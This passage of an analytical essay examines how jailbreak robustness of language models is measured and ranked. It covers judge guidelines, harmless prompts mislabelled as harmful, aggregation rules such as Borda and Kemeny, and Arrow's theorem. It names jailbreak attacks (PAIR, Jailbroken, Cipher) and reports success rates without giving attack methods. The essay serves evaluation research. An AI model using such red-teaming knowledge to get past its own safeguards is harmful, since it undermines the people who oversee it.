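Part of the disagreement between judges comes from vague instructions. A judge that must decide whether a response is "harmful" has to choose its own threshold. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead provides a separate guideline for each of 200 harmful questions. Each guideline lists the items and steps that a useful answer would contain, 4.3 on average, and the score is the share of these that the judge finds in the response.

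In one study, three judge models scored ten attacks on five models. The variance between the judges' scores was 0.0077 when they followed guidelines, about 82% lower than the 0.043 to 0.045 for the scoring methods of StrongREJECT, HarmBench and PAIR. Guidelines also reduced false positives. When a model only rephrased the harmful request, HarmBench's method counted 64% of the responses as successes, compared with 17% for StrongREJECT's method and 5% for the guidelines.

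Judges could agree with one another and all be wrong, so Huang and colleagues also asked two experts to label 700 responses. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the three judges between 89% and 97% of the time. This is good evidence that automatic judges are not inherently unreliable. But the agreement rates pool all the models, so a judge could still be harsher on some models than on others. Writing a guideline also takes expert work, and the judge doesn't count harmful content that the guideline omits.

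Even with better scoring, the order of the models varies from attack to attack. Six of the ten attacks ran on all five models, and their published scores give a Kendall's W of 0.56 and an average ρ of 0.47, about the same as the average ρ of 0.49 in the earlier comparison of 13 attacks on ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model against four of the six attacks but ranked third against PAIR, where all five scores were within four points of each other. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that inconsistent judging isn't the main reason rankings differ between attacks.

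### Harmless questions labelled harmful

Even a perfect judge can't fix a prompt set that contains harmless questions. Suppose a share h of the questions is harmless, and a model answers a share b of those and a share α of the harmful ones. If the test counts every answer as a successful attack, the measured rate is

(1 − h) × α + h × b.

If a jailbreak prompt set includes harmless questions and every model answers all of them, the gaps between models shrink but the order stays the same. If some models refuse more of the harmless questions than others, the test penalizes the more helpful models, which can change the order. Suppose 30% of the questions are harmless. Model A answers 10% of the harmful questions and 95% of the harmless ones, while model B answers 25% and 40%. The measured attack success rate is 35.5% for A and 29.5% for B, so B looks more robust even though it answers two and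 a half times as many harmful questions.

The 160 questions in Chouldechova and colleagues' repetition experiment illustrate the problem. They come from *JailbreakRadar*, for which Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten questions for each of 16 types of policy violation, using earlier datasets and a language model's suggestions. Two people reviewed every question, but the ones about adult content still include "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?"

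Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten questions in this category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one question, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several questions asked whether the model could do something forbidden, but didn't ask it to do so. With so few clear violations, the high success rates are weak evidence of how well the models resist attacks.

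The published rates also suggest that harmless questions affect the order. Without any attack, Llama 3 answered 39% of the 160 questions and Llama 2 answered 31%, so Llama 2 looks safer. But three well-known jailbreak templates succeeded on only 0% to 2% of the questions with Llama 3, compared with 13% to 20% with Llama 2. Llama 3 probably answered many ordinary questions when they were asked directly, then refused the same questions when they came in a familiar jailbreak template. It would be strange for a template to make Llama 3 safer if most of the questions it had answered were dangerous.

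Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing questions more strictly. They started with 1,823 questions from six datasets and kept 200, most of which they rewrote. They rejected questions that were too broad or whose answers would be equally useful for a legitimate purpose. They also required every tested model to refuse each of the 180 questions in the main set when there was no attack. This requirement removes many harmless questions, but it also hides differences in how well the models refuse plain harmful requests. Huang and colleagues left out some open models because they often complied without an attack.

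Developers also disagree about what their models should refuse. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, so a test can penalize a model for following its developer's policy. They recommend using only content that most or all developers consider harmful. This would make comparisons fairer, but a buyer with stricter rules would need extra tests.

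The mix of topics in a prompt set can matter even when every request is harmful. Chu and colleagues found 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, the source of all three columns in the six-model table. These make up about 4.6% of the set. Training a model specifically to refuse questions about bombs could therefore improve its score by up to 4.6 points on a test that used all of AdvBench, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring models in the table.

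## Rules for combining attack results into one ranking

The three columns of the six-model table would give different rankings even if a perfect judge had scored every response. An aggregation rule combines them into the single ranking a leaderboard needs. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this problem to an election, with models as candidates and tests as voters. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine the scores themselves, from ordinal benchmarks, which use only the order of the models on each test. Four common rules, two of each kind, give four different rankings of the six models.

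### Four rules and four rankings

The mean is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of attacks. Deniz and colleagues use it for the published overall score. Using the mean assumes that a point is worth the same for every attack, which is doubtful here because PAIR scores whole searches and the other two tests score single responses.

The minimum rule ranks each model by its lowest score against any attack. Like the mean, it requires scores that are comparable across attacks, since otherwise the lowest can't be identified, but it ignores all the other scores. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) traces both rules to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. The mean follows the utilitarian principle of maximising the total, and the minimum follows the egalitarian principle of making the worst result as good as possible.

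Pairwise majority ranks model A above model B if A does better than B against more attacks than B does better than A. It uses only the order of the models within each column, so a large gap counts the same as a small one. Majorities can form a cycle, which produces no ranking, but they don't in this table.

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on each attack. With six models, first place on an attack is worth five points and last place none. This produces the same order as ranking by average rank or by mean win rate, the share of all comparisons that a model wins. Grok 4.1 wins 12 of its 15 comparisons, or 80%. Zhang and Hardt describe mean win rate as the usual method for ordinal benchmarks such as HELM, a broad test suite for language models. The Borda count gives every step in rank the same weight, so the difference between first and second place counts as much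 as the difference between fifth and sixth.

The table gives each model's result under the four rules, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Mean | Minimum | Models beaten by majority | Borda count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 90.21 (1) | 75 (1) | 4 (2) | 11 (2) |
| Grok 4.1 | 78.07 (2) | 38 (3) | 5 (1) | 12 (1) |
| Grok 4 | 73.17 (3) | 23 (4) | 2 (4) | 9 (3) |
| Claude-3.5 | 70.54 (4) | 41 (2) | 3 (3) | 8 (4) |
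| Gemini 3 | 70.35 (5) | 20 (5) | 1 (5) | 4 (5) |
| Grok 3 | 47.36 (6) | 0 (6) | 0 (6) | 1 (6) |

GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 swap places because GPT-5 loses to Grok 4.1 twice by about 0.3 points and beats it once by 37. The cardinal rules put GPT-5 ahead because of its large win, while majority rule and the Borda count put Grok 4.1 ahead because of its two narrow wins.

The two ordinal rules order Claude-3.5 and Grok 4 differently. Claude-3.5 wins by majority because it ranks higher on two of the three attacks, PAIR and Jailbroken, by two places each. The Borda count adds up the places, which puts Grok 4 ahead by one point because it comes first on Cipher and Claude-3.5 comes last, five places lower.

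Every model scores lowest on PAIR, so ranking models by their minimum score gives the same order as ranking them by PAIR alone. Claude-3.5 places second under this rule because it scores 41 to Grok 4.1's 38, a difference of about three requests if the sample was roughly 100.

All four rules put Gemini 3 fifth and Grok 3 last. Most of that agreement follows from dominance, because the mean, majority and the Borda count always rank a model above any model it dominates, and the minimum ranks it either above or level with that model. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) gives a similar example with five candidates, where three ordinal rules produce three different orders that all respect dominance.

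### How much of the disagreement is noise

Majority rule and the Borda count could require a lead of at least one point to win a comparison, and otherwise give each model half a win. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Claude-3.5 would then tie on Jailbroken, and GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 would tie on Cipher.

GPT-5 now has 12 Borda points and Grok 4.1 has 10, and the Borda count gives the same order as the mean. GPT-5 also comes first by majority, with Grok 4.1 and Claude-3.5 tied for second. The dispute over first place therefore comes from differences within sampling error, so a leaderboard that uses ranks should set a margin before it counts wins. One point is an arbitrary margin, and a better one would depend on the number of requests used to compute each column.

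Using more attacks also reduces the disagreement between rules. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks and ten models, the mean and the average rank give the same top three models. They differ on the order of the next two, Qwen2.5-Max and Llama-3-8B, and of some models at the bottom that the data could barely separate. The minimum, which ranks models by their worst case, still puts a different model first. The highest success rate of any attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash is 64%, compared with 68.5% for o1-mini, which comes first under the other two rules.

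*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a contest between AI agents, where different voting rules reshuffled the middle of the ranking but left the very top and bottom the same. But the top can also change. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 entries, including a human baseline, on GLUE, a set of language tests. Under a rule that counts only first places, humans rose 13 places to second because they had the best score on several tests and mediocre scores on others.

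### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. For each possible ranking, it counts how often an attack puts two models in the opposite order, and adds up the counts over all pairs and attacks. If d(σ, σₜ) is the number of pairs on which ranking σ disagrees with attack t, the rule minimises

d(σ, σ₁) + d(σ, σ₂) + … + d(σ, σₖ).

In the six-model table, the three attacks agree on seven pairs and split two to one on the other eight. Any ranking must disagree with at least one attack on each of those eight pairs, so the lowest possible total is eight disagreements. The majority ranking has eight, so it is the Kemeny ranking. The Borda ranking has nine, and the rankings by mean and minimum have ten each. When the majorities contain no cycles or ties, the majority and Kemeny rankings are always the same. Kemeny's rule is useful mainly because it also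 produces a ranking when there is a cycle.

Cycles may be uncommon in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by several criteria, such as accuracy and speed, and majorities gave a consistent order in 93.65% of 198,702 cases. The rate could differ when the criteria are jailbreak attacks.

The Kemeny rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose the models have one true order, and each attack produces a ranking that differs from it through independent random errors, with rankings further from the true order being less likely. Under the Mallows model, a standard version of this assumption, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. This justification is weak for jailbreaks if a filter blocks ciphers but not persuasion, because the attacks' rankings then differ for a systematic reason and there may be no single true order.

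The main practical objection to Kemeny rankings is that they can be slow to compute. The simplest method checks every possible ranking: 720 for six models, 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Better algorithms avoid most of this work, and for a dozen models the computing time hardly matters. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large table. According to *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022), even verifying that a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard, so readers can't always check a large leaderboard by hand, as they can with a mean.

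### The case for each rule

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue for Kemeny's rule over the mean. Their main objection to the mean is that tests often use different scales. In one of their examples, with three systems and six tests, scores run from 10 to 15 on one test and from 0.01 to 0.03 on another, so the mean ranks the systems in the same order as the test with the larger scores. Kemeny's rule is slow to compute, so they approximate it with the Borda count. An earlier proof shows that the Borda ranking has at most five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking, and the gap is usually much smaller.

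Robustness scores all run from 0 to 100, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The standard deviation of the six models' scores is 23 points on PAIR, 11 on Jailbroken and 12 on Cipher, so PAIR has about twice as much influence as either of the other attacks on the differences between the models' means. If we rescale each attack's scores to the same standard deviation before averaging, Gemini 3 moves above Claude-3.5. It isn't obvious that we should rescale, since PAIR's wider spread may reflect real differences that the other attacks miss.

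Colombo and colleagues also simulated 20 systems on 20 tests and replaced some tests with ones that favoured the opposite order. Ranking by the mean put more than three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order after they had replaced two to five tests, depending on how far apart the systems were. A Borda count over individual results did as badly after five to ten replacements. A two-step version, which ranks the systems within each test and then combines those rankings, did as badly after ten or eleven.

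This is an advantage for a jailbreak table, where one faulty judge or badly implemented attack can corrupt a whole column. But the simulation probably exaggerates the advantage, because its corrupted scores were spread at least as widely as the genuine ones and had no upper limit, so they could easily dominate a mean. Robustness scores run only from 0 to 100, so a single corrupted column can move a model's mean by at most 100 points divided by the number of attacks.

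*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) supports the Borda count on other grounds. Among five voting rules applied to Scottish elections, the Borda count most often came closest to meeting two of the conditions in Arrow's theorem on voting.

Rofin and colleagues recommend different rules for different purposes. They suggest the Borda count when every position in the ranking matters. To find a system that beats each of the others in a direct comparison, they suggest majority-based rules such as Copeland's, which ranks each system by how many others it beats minus how many beat it. For users who want to avoid poor results, they suggest a rule that favours the systems that come last on the fewest tests. On the six-model table, that rule would penalise Claude-3.5 for coming last on Cipher, even though ranking by minimum score puts it second. Avoiding poor results can therefore mean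 avoiding low ranks or avoiding low scores.

The best argument for using the mean to combine jailbreak results is that it takes into account the size of the gaps between models. A gap of 37 successful attacks per hundred requests matters more in practice than a gap of a third of one. The Borda count and majority rule discard that information to avoid comparing unlike scores. This makes sense when one column measures refusals and another measures harm on a five-point scale, but less so when the same judge has scored every column on the same requests.

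### Weights

An ordinary mean gives each of the three attacks a weight of one third. A weighted mean replaces these with chosen weights that add up to 1:

weighted mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

To see how much the weights matter for two models, we can find the point at which their weighted means are equal. GPT-5 leads Grok 4.1 by 37 points on PAIR and trails by an average of 0.30 on the other two attacks. If w is PAIR's weight and the others share the rest equally, the two models tie when

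37w = 0.30 × (1 − w),

which gives w = 0.8%. GPT-5 stays ahead at any higher weight.

The mean puts Claude-3.5 ahead of Gemini 3 by only 0.19 points. Claude-3.5 trails by 24.60 points on Cipher and leads by an average of 12.59 on the other two. If c is Cipher's weight, the tie comes at

24.60c = 12.59 × (1 − c),

or c = 33.8%, just above the equal weight of 33.3%.

We can also consider all possible weights at once. If every way of dividing the total weight among the three attacks is equally likely, GPT-5 comes first about 96% of the time, but Claude-3.5 beats Gemini 3 only 54% of the time. A leaderboard could print these percentages next to the ranks to show that first place hardly depends on the weights, while fourth place depends heavily on them. The percentages don't account for sampling error, so a ranking also needs confidence intervals.

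Rofin and colleagues look for weights that would make a particular system the winner under majority voting. The same approach works for a weighted mean. Suitable weights can put GPT-5, Grok 4.1 or Grok 4 first, but no weights put Claude-3.5 first, although it comes second on two of the three attacks. A buyer looking for the most robust of these models can therefore rule out Claude-3.5 without deciding how much each attack matters, as long as a weighted mean is the right kind of rule.

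Someone still has to choose the weights for a published ranking. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for their nine areas of safety, security and privacy, each designed for a different use, such as healthcare or writing code. Among the top 15 models, four came first under at least one set, and switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o ranked first with the research weights and fourteenth with the coding weights. These weights cover much more than jailbreaks, but weights for attacks could also be chosen to suit each use. For example, a company whose customers write in many languages might give more weight to translation attacks.

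### Near-copies of an attack

Weighting every attack equally gives more weight to kinds of attack that appear in more versions. Suppose a tester adds two slightly different versions of Cipher to the table, and each model scores about the same on them as on the original. Cipher then fills three of five columns, so its weight in the mean rises from 33% to 60%, although nobody has decided that ciphers matter more.

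The effect depends on the rule:

- The mean still puts GPT-5 first, but Gemini 3 moves almost ten points ahead of Claude-3.5.
- The Borda count puts Grok 4 second, ahead of GPT-5.
- Majority simply copies the Cipher column, because three attacks outvote two. Grok 4 rises from fourth to first, and Claude-3.5 drops from third to last.
- The minimum doesn't change, because each model's lowest score is still on PAIR.

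Adding many near-copies of an attack tends to lower every model's minimum score if the results have some random error, because each copy is another chance for a model to score unusually low.

When every test counts equally, anyone who can add tests can favour a model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes this problem for leaderboards on which people vote between two models' answers. Many such leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from paired comparisons. Earlier research found that this method implicitly ranks by Borda count. Because all votes count equally, users can raise a model's rank through the prompts they choose. A developer would gain the same advantage on a jailbreak leaderboard by contributing twenty variants of an attack that its model resists, even without intending to cheat.

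Near-copies also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Zhang and Hardt point out that a tester could get a very stable benchmark by copying one test many times, but the benchmark would still measure only what that one test measures.

The usual way to keep a large family of attacks from dominating the ranking is to group attacks by family. Rofin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A tester can divide each attack's weight by the number of attacks in its family, so that every family counts equally, or rank the models within each family and then combine the family rankings. Both methods depend on how the tester assigns attacks to families.

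The attacks in the six-model table don't fall into obvious groups. PAIR is the only adaptive attack, so we might group Jailbroken with Cipher and give PAIR half the weight. Claude-3.5 then rises to third on the weighted mean. But PAIR and Jailbroken produce similar rankings, while Cipher's is nearly unrelated to either. If we group attacks by their results instead, Cipher gets half the weight and Claude-3.5 drops to fifth. Both groupings are reasonable, but grouping by method lets the tester choose the groups before seeing any scores.

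Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, avoid sharp boundaries between families of attacks. The tester chooses a measure of distance between tests, and a formula makes nearby tests share weight. Their conditions require that every test keeps some weight, that small changes to a test change the weights only slightly, and that a near-copy takes weight from its neighbours and not from distant tests. Testers could then add new attacks to a suite without redrawing the families. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the method to any measure of distance. The tester still has to choose that measure, and for PAIR, Jailbroken and Cipher this again means choosing whether to compare attacks by method or by results.

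Another approach is to use the squared Kemeny rule, which squares each attack's number of disagreements with the combined ranking before adding them up. This heavily penalizes a ranking that strongly contradicts even one attack. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) found in simulations that the ordinary Kemeny rule tends to favor the largest group of similar rankings. With three copies of Cipher, the ordinary rule gives Cipher's own ranking. Under the squared rule, the copies still influence the result, but two compromise rankings tie for best. Both put Grok 4.1 first and Grok 3 last, with Claude-3.5 in fourth or fifth place.

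### Saturated attacks

Adding a saturated attack changes none of the four rankings if every model scores exactly 100 against it, but it makes the models look safer and more alike on the mean. Seven such attacks would raise Grok 3's mean from 47 to 84, but its minimum would stay at zero because PAIR would still succeed on every request. A regulator that set a pass mark for the mean would therefore have to raise the mark whenever old attacks stopped working.

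Nearly saturated attacks are a bigger problem for rules based on ranks. The top three models on Jailbroken are almost tied, but the first gets two more Borda points than the third, which is more than Grok 4.1's entire lead over GPT-5.

Large suites contain many attacks that a particular model resists completely. In Jailbreak Foundry, leaving out the attacks that never worked on GPT-OSS-120B raises the mean attack success rate against the model from 9.13% to 18.3%. Fang and colleagues warn that a single robustness score can hide large pockets of vulnerability.

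A tester can remove attacks that no longer distinguish between any of the models, and report how many they removed. Removing every attack that fails against a particular model would be unfair, because that model may really resist the attack, and the attack may still work on others. Old attacks are still worth running separately, in case a new version of a model becomes vulnerable to them again.

### Missing results

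Testers often can't fill every cell of the table. An attack may cost too much to run on every model, or a developer may withdraw a model before the test ends. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers four attack families but tests a third model, Fable 5.1, on only two of them. The study marks the empty cells as "not run" so that readers don't mistake them for a success rate of zero, and compares all three models on the two families they share.

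A partly filled cell is harder to spot. In the same study, PAIR had a success rate of 7.66% against Opus 4.8 and 4.70% against Fable 5, but the test of Fable 5 covered only 27 of 55 subcategories of harm. Finishing the test could not have reduced the number of successful attacks, but it could have raised or lowered the success rate, depending on whether the remaining subcategories were easier or harder to attack.

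A missing result can raise a model's rank. Grok 3's PAIR result is the most damaging in the table. If nobody had run PAIR on Grok 3, the average of its two remaining scores would be 71.04, which would move it from last place to fourth, ahead of Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3.

Dropping PAIR for all the models would be consistent, but it would put Grok 4 first and GPT-5 third. Dropping Grok 3 would keep all three attacks but leave that model out of the ranking. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that discarding data in these ways can bias a ranking. They propose keeping the incomplete results. Their method averages over every position the untested model could have taken in the missing column, treating each as equally likely, and applies the Borda count to the average.

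Grok 3 could have taken any of six positions on PAIR, so it would get the average, 2.5 points, for that column. Its total would be 3.5, against 3.17 for Gemini 3. Grok 3 would rise to fifth, which is a smaller error than the simple average makes, but it would still rank above Gemini 3, which beat it easily on both attacks they had both faced. With only three columns, a neutral guess about one can outweigh the evidence from the other two.

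Majority-based rules can instead compare each pair of models on the attacks tested on both. By this comparison, Gemini 3 beats Grok 3 by two attacks to none, and Copeland's rule, one of these methods, keeps Grok 3 in last place. Rofin and colleagues tested this approach by randomly deleting scores from three sets of language and video tests. Copeland's rule kept the top seven more stable than the mean did on two of the sets and did about as well on the third.

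The method has its own weakness, because it compares different pairs on different sets of results. On the video tests, humans had results for only 6 of the 11 tasks, yet they won under the majority-based rules. Scores are also rarely missing at random. If testers skip the most expensive attacks, or developers publish only favourable results, no rule can recover the missing scores.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that public results for AI agents often don't show which of two closely ranked systems is better once the comparison uses only shared tests and allows for uncertainty. When a system is missing scores, a leaderboard can show how uncertain its rank is by calculating the best and worst ranks it could have. For example, without its PAIR score, Grok 3 could have a mean anywhere from 47.4 to 80.7, which would place it anywhere from sixth to second.

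## What Arrow's theorem implies for safety rankings

Four reasonable rules put the same six models in four different orders, and there is a limit to how much a better rule could help. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of modest conditions in every case. Arrow was writing about voters who rank candidates, and Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. In a table of jailbreak results, each attack corresponds to a voter and each model to a candidate.

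### Five conditions and a conflict

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of attack rankings, however odd.
- Complete and transitive order: the result ranks every pair of models, possibly as tied, and if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- Weak Pareto: if every attack ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the overall order of A and B depends only on how each attack ranks those two.
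- Non-dictatorship: no single attack settles the order of every pair regardless of the other attacks.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three models and two attacks. With only two models, pairwise majority meets all five. The theorem therefore applies to leaderboards that rank three or more models, but not to a developer's comparison of a new version with its predecessor.

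Each of the rules discussed so far breaks at least one condition.

| Rule | Condition it breaks | Can adding a model reorder two others? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | IIA | No |
| Minimum | IIA | No |
| Borda count | IIA | Yes |
| Kemeny's rule | IIA | Yes |
| Pairwise majority | Transitive order | No |
| PAIR alone | Non-dictatorship | No |
| Dominance | Complete order | No |

IIA is stricter than its name suggests. Adding Grok 3 to a table never changes the means of two other models, but ranking by the mean still violates IIA because the mean depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If GPT-5's PAIR score fell from 75 to 38.5, each attack would still rank GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 in the same order, but the mean would put Grok 4.1 ahead. Many people would consider taking the size of the gaps into account a strength of the mean.

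### A proof by decisive sets

We can show that if a rule meets the first four conditions, one attack must be a dictator. To keep the argument short, we assume that no two models tie under any attack.

A set of attacks is decisive for model A over model B if A ranks above B overall whenever A is more robust than B to every attack in the set, regardless of how the two models compare on other attacks.

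**Step 1: power over one pair spreads to all pairs.** Suppose a set S gets its way on A over B when it meets full opposition, so that every attack in S ranks A above B, every other attack ranks B above A, and the overall ranking puts A first. Take a third model, C, and any table in which every attack in S ranks A above C. Now place B between A and C for the attacks in S, and above both of them for all other attacks. Three things follow:

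- The overall ranking puts A above B, because S gets its way on that pair.
- It puts B above C, because every attack does (weak Pareto).
- It therefore puts A above C (transitivity).

We chose where to place B, but by IIA its position has no effect on the overall order of A and C. The attacks outside S could also rank A and C either way, so S is decisive for A over C. A similar argument, with C placed above A, shows that S is decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps shows that S is decisive for every pair of models.

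**Step 2: a decisive set can shrink.** Suppose S is decisive and contains at least two attacks. Split it into two parts, S₁ and S₂, and consider this table:

| Attacks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A | B | C |
| S₂ | B | C | A |
| All others | C | A | B |

Every attack in S ranks B above C, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts A above C, it agrees with S₁ against every other attack, so by step 1 S₁ is decisive for all pairs. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, and B is above C, so B is above A. Only the attacks in S₂ rank B above A, so S₂ is decisive for all pairs. In either case, a set smaller than S is decisive for all pairs.

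**Step 3.** The set of all attacks is decisive by weak Pareto. We can apply Step 2 repeatedly to shrink this set to a single decisive attack, which is a dictator.

The first two steps of the proof both need universal domain, because each constructs a table with the particular orderings it requires. The proof also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The theorem might therefore not apply to real jailbreak scores if those orderings don't occur in practice, or if the ranking method takes the size of the gaps into account.

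### Third models and the Borda count

The six-model table shows a clear violation of IIA. The table below gives the Borda points that the top four models by published score earn against one another, and the points they gain when Gemini 3 and Grok 3 are added.

| Model | Among the four | Against Gemini 3 and Grok 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
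| Claude-3.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Among the four models, Claude-3.5 beats Grok 4 by 4 points to 3. With all six, it loses 8 to 9. The order of the two on each attack is unchanged, with Claude-3.5 ahead on PAIR and Jailbroken and Grok 4 ahead on Cipher. Grok 4 gains two more points than Claude-3.5 from the larger comparison because Claude-3.5 loses to both added models on Cipher. The reversal still occurs when a win requires a lead of at least one point on an attack, so tiny gaps don't explain it.

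A buyer choosing between Claude-3.5 and Grok 4 would have no reason to care whether Grok 3 was also tested. But the developer of Grok 4, which also made the older Grok 3, would have a reason to care.

Zhang and Hardt construct a clearer example of this incentive. Three models take nine tests, and the first two tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model then joins and places directly below the second on every test. This gives the second model nine more wins and the first only six, so the second now leads by 19 to 16. Because the newcomer behaves like a slightly weaker copy of the second model, a developer could raise its flagship's rank on a win-rate leaderboard by entering a worse version of it.

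Adding a model to a ranking can also reverse the order of two others in measured data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

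### Cycles in published jailbreak scores

Pairwise majority avoids this problem because it compares two models using only the results for those two. Its weakness is that it can produce a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table in step 2 of the proof is an example if each row stands for one attack.

The jailbreak results that Deniz and colleagues published for twenty models come close to a cycle at the very top.

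| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 98.00 | 99.83 | 99.90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.00 | 99.72 | 99.65 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.00 | 99.93 | 98.30 |

The 122B model beats the 27B model on Jailbroken and Cipher. The 27B model beats the 35B model on PAIR and Cipher. The 35B and 122B models tie, with one win each and equal scores on PAIR. If PAIR had succeeded on one more request against the 122B model, the 35B model would have beaten it, and the three models would form a cycle.

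Most of these gaps are too small to trust. The PAIR gap is probably a single request, and the 122B model's lead over the 27B model on Jailbroken is about six responses out of roughly 5,200. If a win requires a lead of at least one point, the cycle disappears and the 27B model comes first. But its lead over the 122B model then depends on that one PAIR request.

The same twenty rows contain one full cycle. GPT-20B, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B, scored 72.00 on PAIR, 99.64 on Jailbroken and 91.37 on Cipher. GPT-5 beats GPT-20B on PAIR and Cipher, GPT-20B beats Grok 4.1 on PAIR and Jailbroken, and Grok 4.1 beats GPT-5 on Jailbroken and Cipher. Grok 4.1 leads GPT-5 by only about 0.3 points on each of those two attacks. With the one-point margin, GPT-5 comes first and the other two tie.

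One cycle is far fewer than the 63 or so that three unrelated attacks would produce. Twenty models form 1,140 groups of three, and about one in 18 of those groups would contain a cycle. The attacks disagree about many pairs of models, but the models differ enough in overall robustness that these disagreements rarely produce a cycle.

### Whoever selects the attacks

Cycles are rare in this table, but someone who could choose attacks freely could produce any pattern at all. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that for every set of pairwise results, including every possible cycle, some collection of rankings produces it by majority. The construction is simple. To make A beat B in a table of six models, add two attacks with these rankings:

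- A, B, C, D, E, F
- F, E, D, C, A, B

Two attacks can both rank A above B but disagree on every other pair, so their other results cancel out. Two such attacks per pair are enough to set every pairwise result independently, so 30 attacks suffice for the 15 pairs in a six-model table. Even with a suite that large, someone could in principle have chosen the ranking first and then selected attacks to produce it.

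In practice, the author must find real attacks that rank the models in the required ways. If every available attack puts one model ahead of another, no selection of attacks can reverse their order. Selection therefore can't change the clearest results in a table, such as GPT-5's lead over Grok 3. The order near the top is easier to change. The three attacks in the six-model table allow seven suites, counting those with only one or two attacks. By mean score, GPT-5 leads in four of them, Grok 4 in two and Grok 4.1 in one. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks, four of the ten models came first, or joint first, against at least one attack.

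*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first, even when all the tasks are respectable and nobody designed them to favour a model. The researchers averaged the results of 55 models over different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. Depending on the combination, at least six different models could come first.

Developers can also influence the ranking after the suite is public. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes training on benchmark data as manipulation of an election in which datasets are the voters. For rules based on ranks, it assumes that moving up on one dataset never lowers a model's overall place. Under that assumption, a developer can train against a published set of jailbreak templates without lowering its model's overall place, as long as the training doesn't weaken the model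 against the other attacks.

A tester can limit the first problem by settling on the list of attacks, and the reasons for it, before seeing any scores. Publishing every column also lets readers check how the ranking changes when they drop one. Neither step helps much if all the attacks available to the tester come from one family.

### Sen's escape: scores on a common scale

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that see only rankings. Jailbreak tests produce percentages, which contain more information, so it may seem that the theorem doesn't matter here. Numbers alone aren't enough, however. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a similar result for learning algorithms that must choose a model from its error scores in three or more environments, meaning sources of data. One of the conditions is that the choice stays the same if we shift and stretch the scores of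 each environment separately:

rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ × rᵢ′, with bᵢ > 0.

Here rᵢ and rᵢ′ are two versions of the scores in environment i, and aᵢ and bᵢ can differ between environments. Under this condition, the environments have no common scale. The only methods that satisfy it along with counterparts of weak Pareto and IIA are those that minimise the error in a single environment, called a dictator in Arrow's terms, and ignore the others.

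The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 what kind of information lets a rule avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If a one-point difference means the same for every voter, a rule can add up the scores. If the levels are comparable, so that 40 for one voter is worse than 50 for another, a rule can compare the candidates' lowest scores. The two requirements are different. Adding ten points to every model's PAIR score would leave the order of the means unchanged, but it could change which attack gives a model its lowest score.

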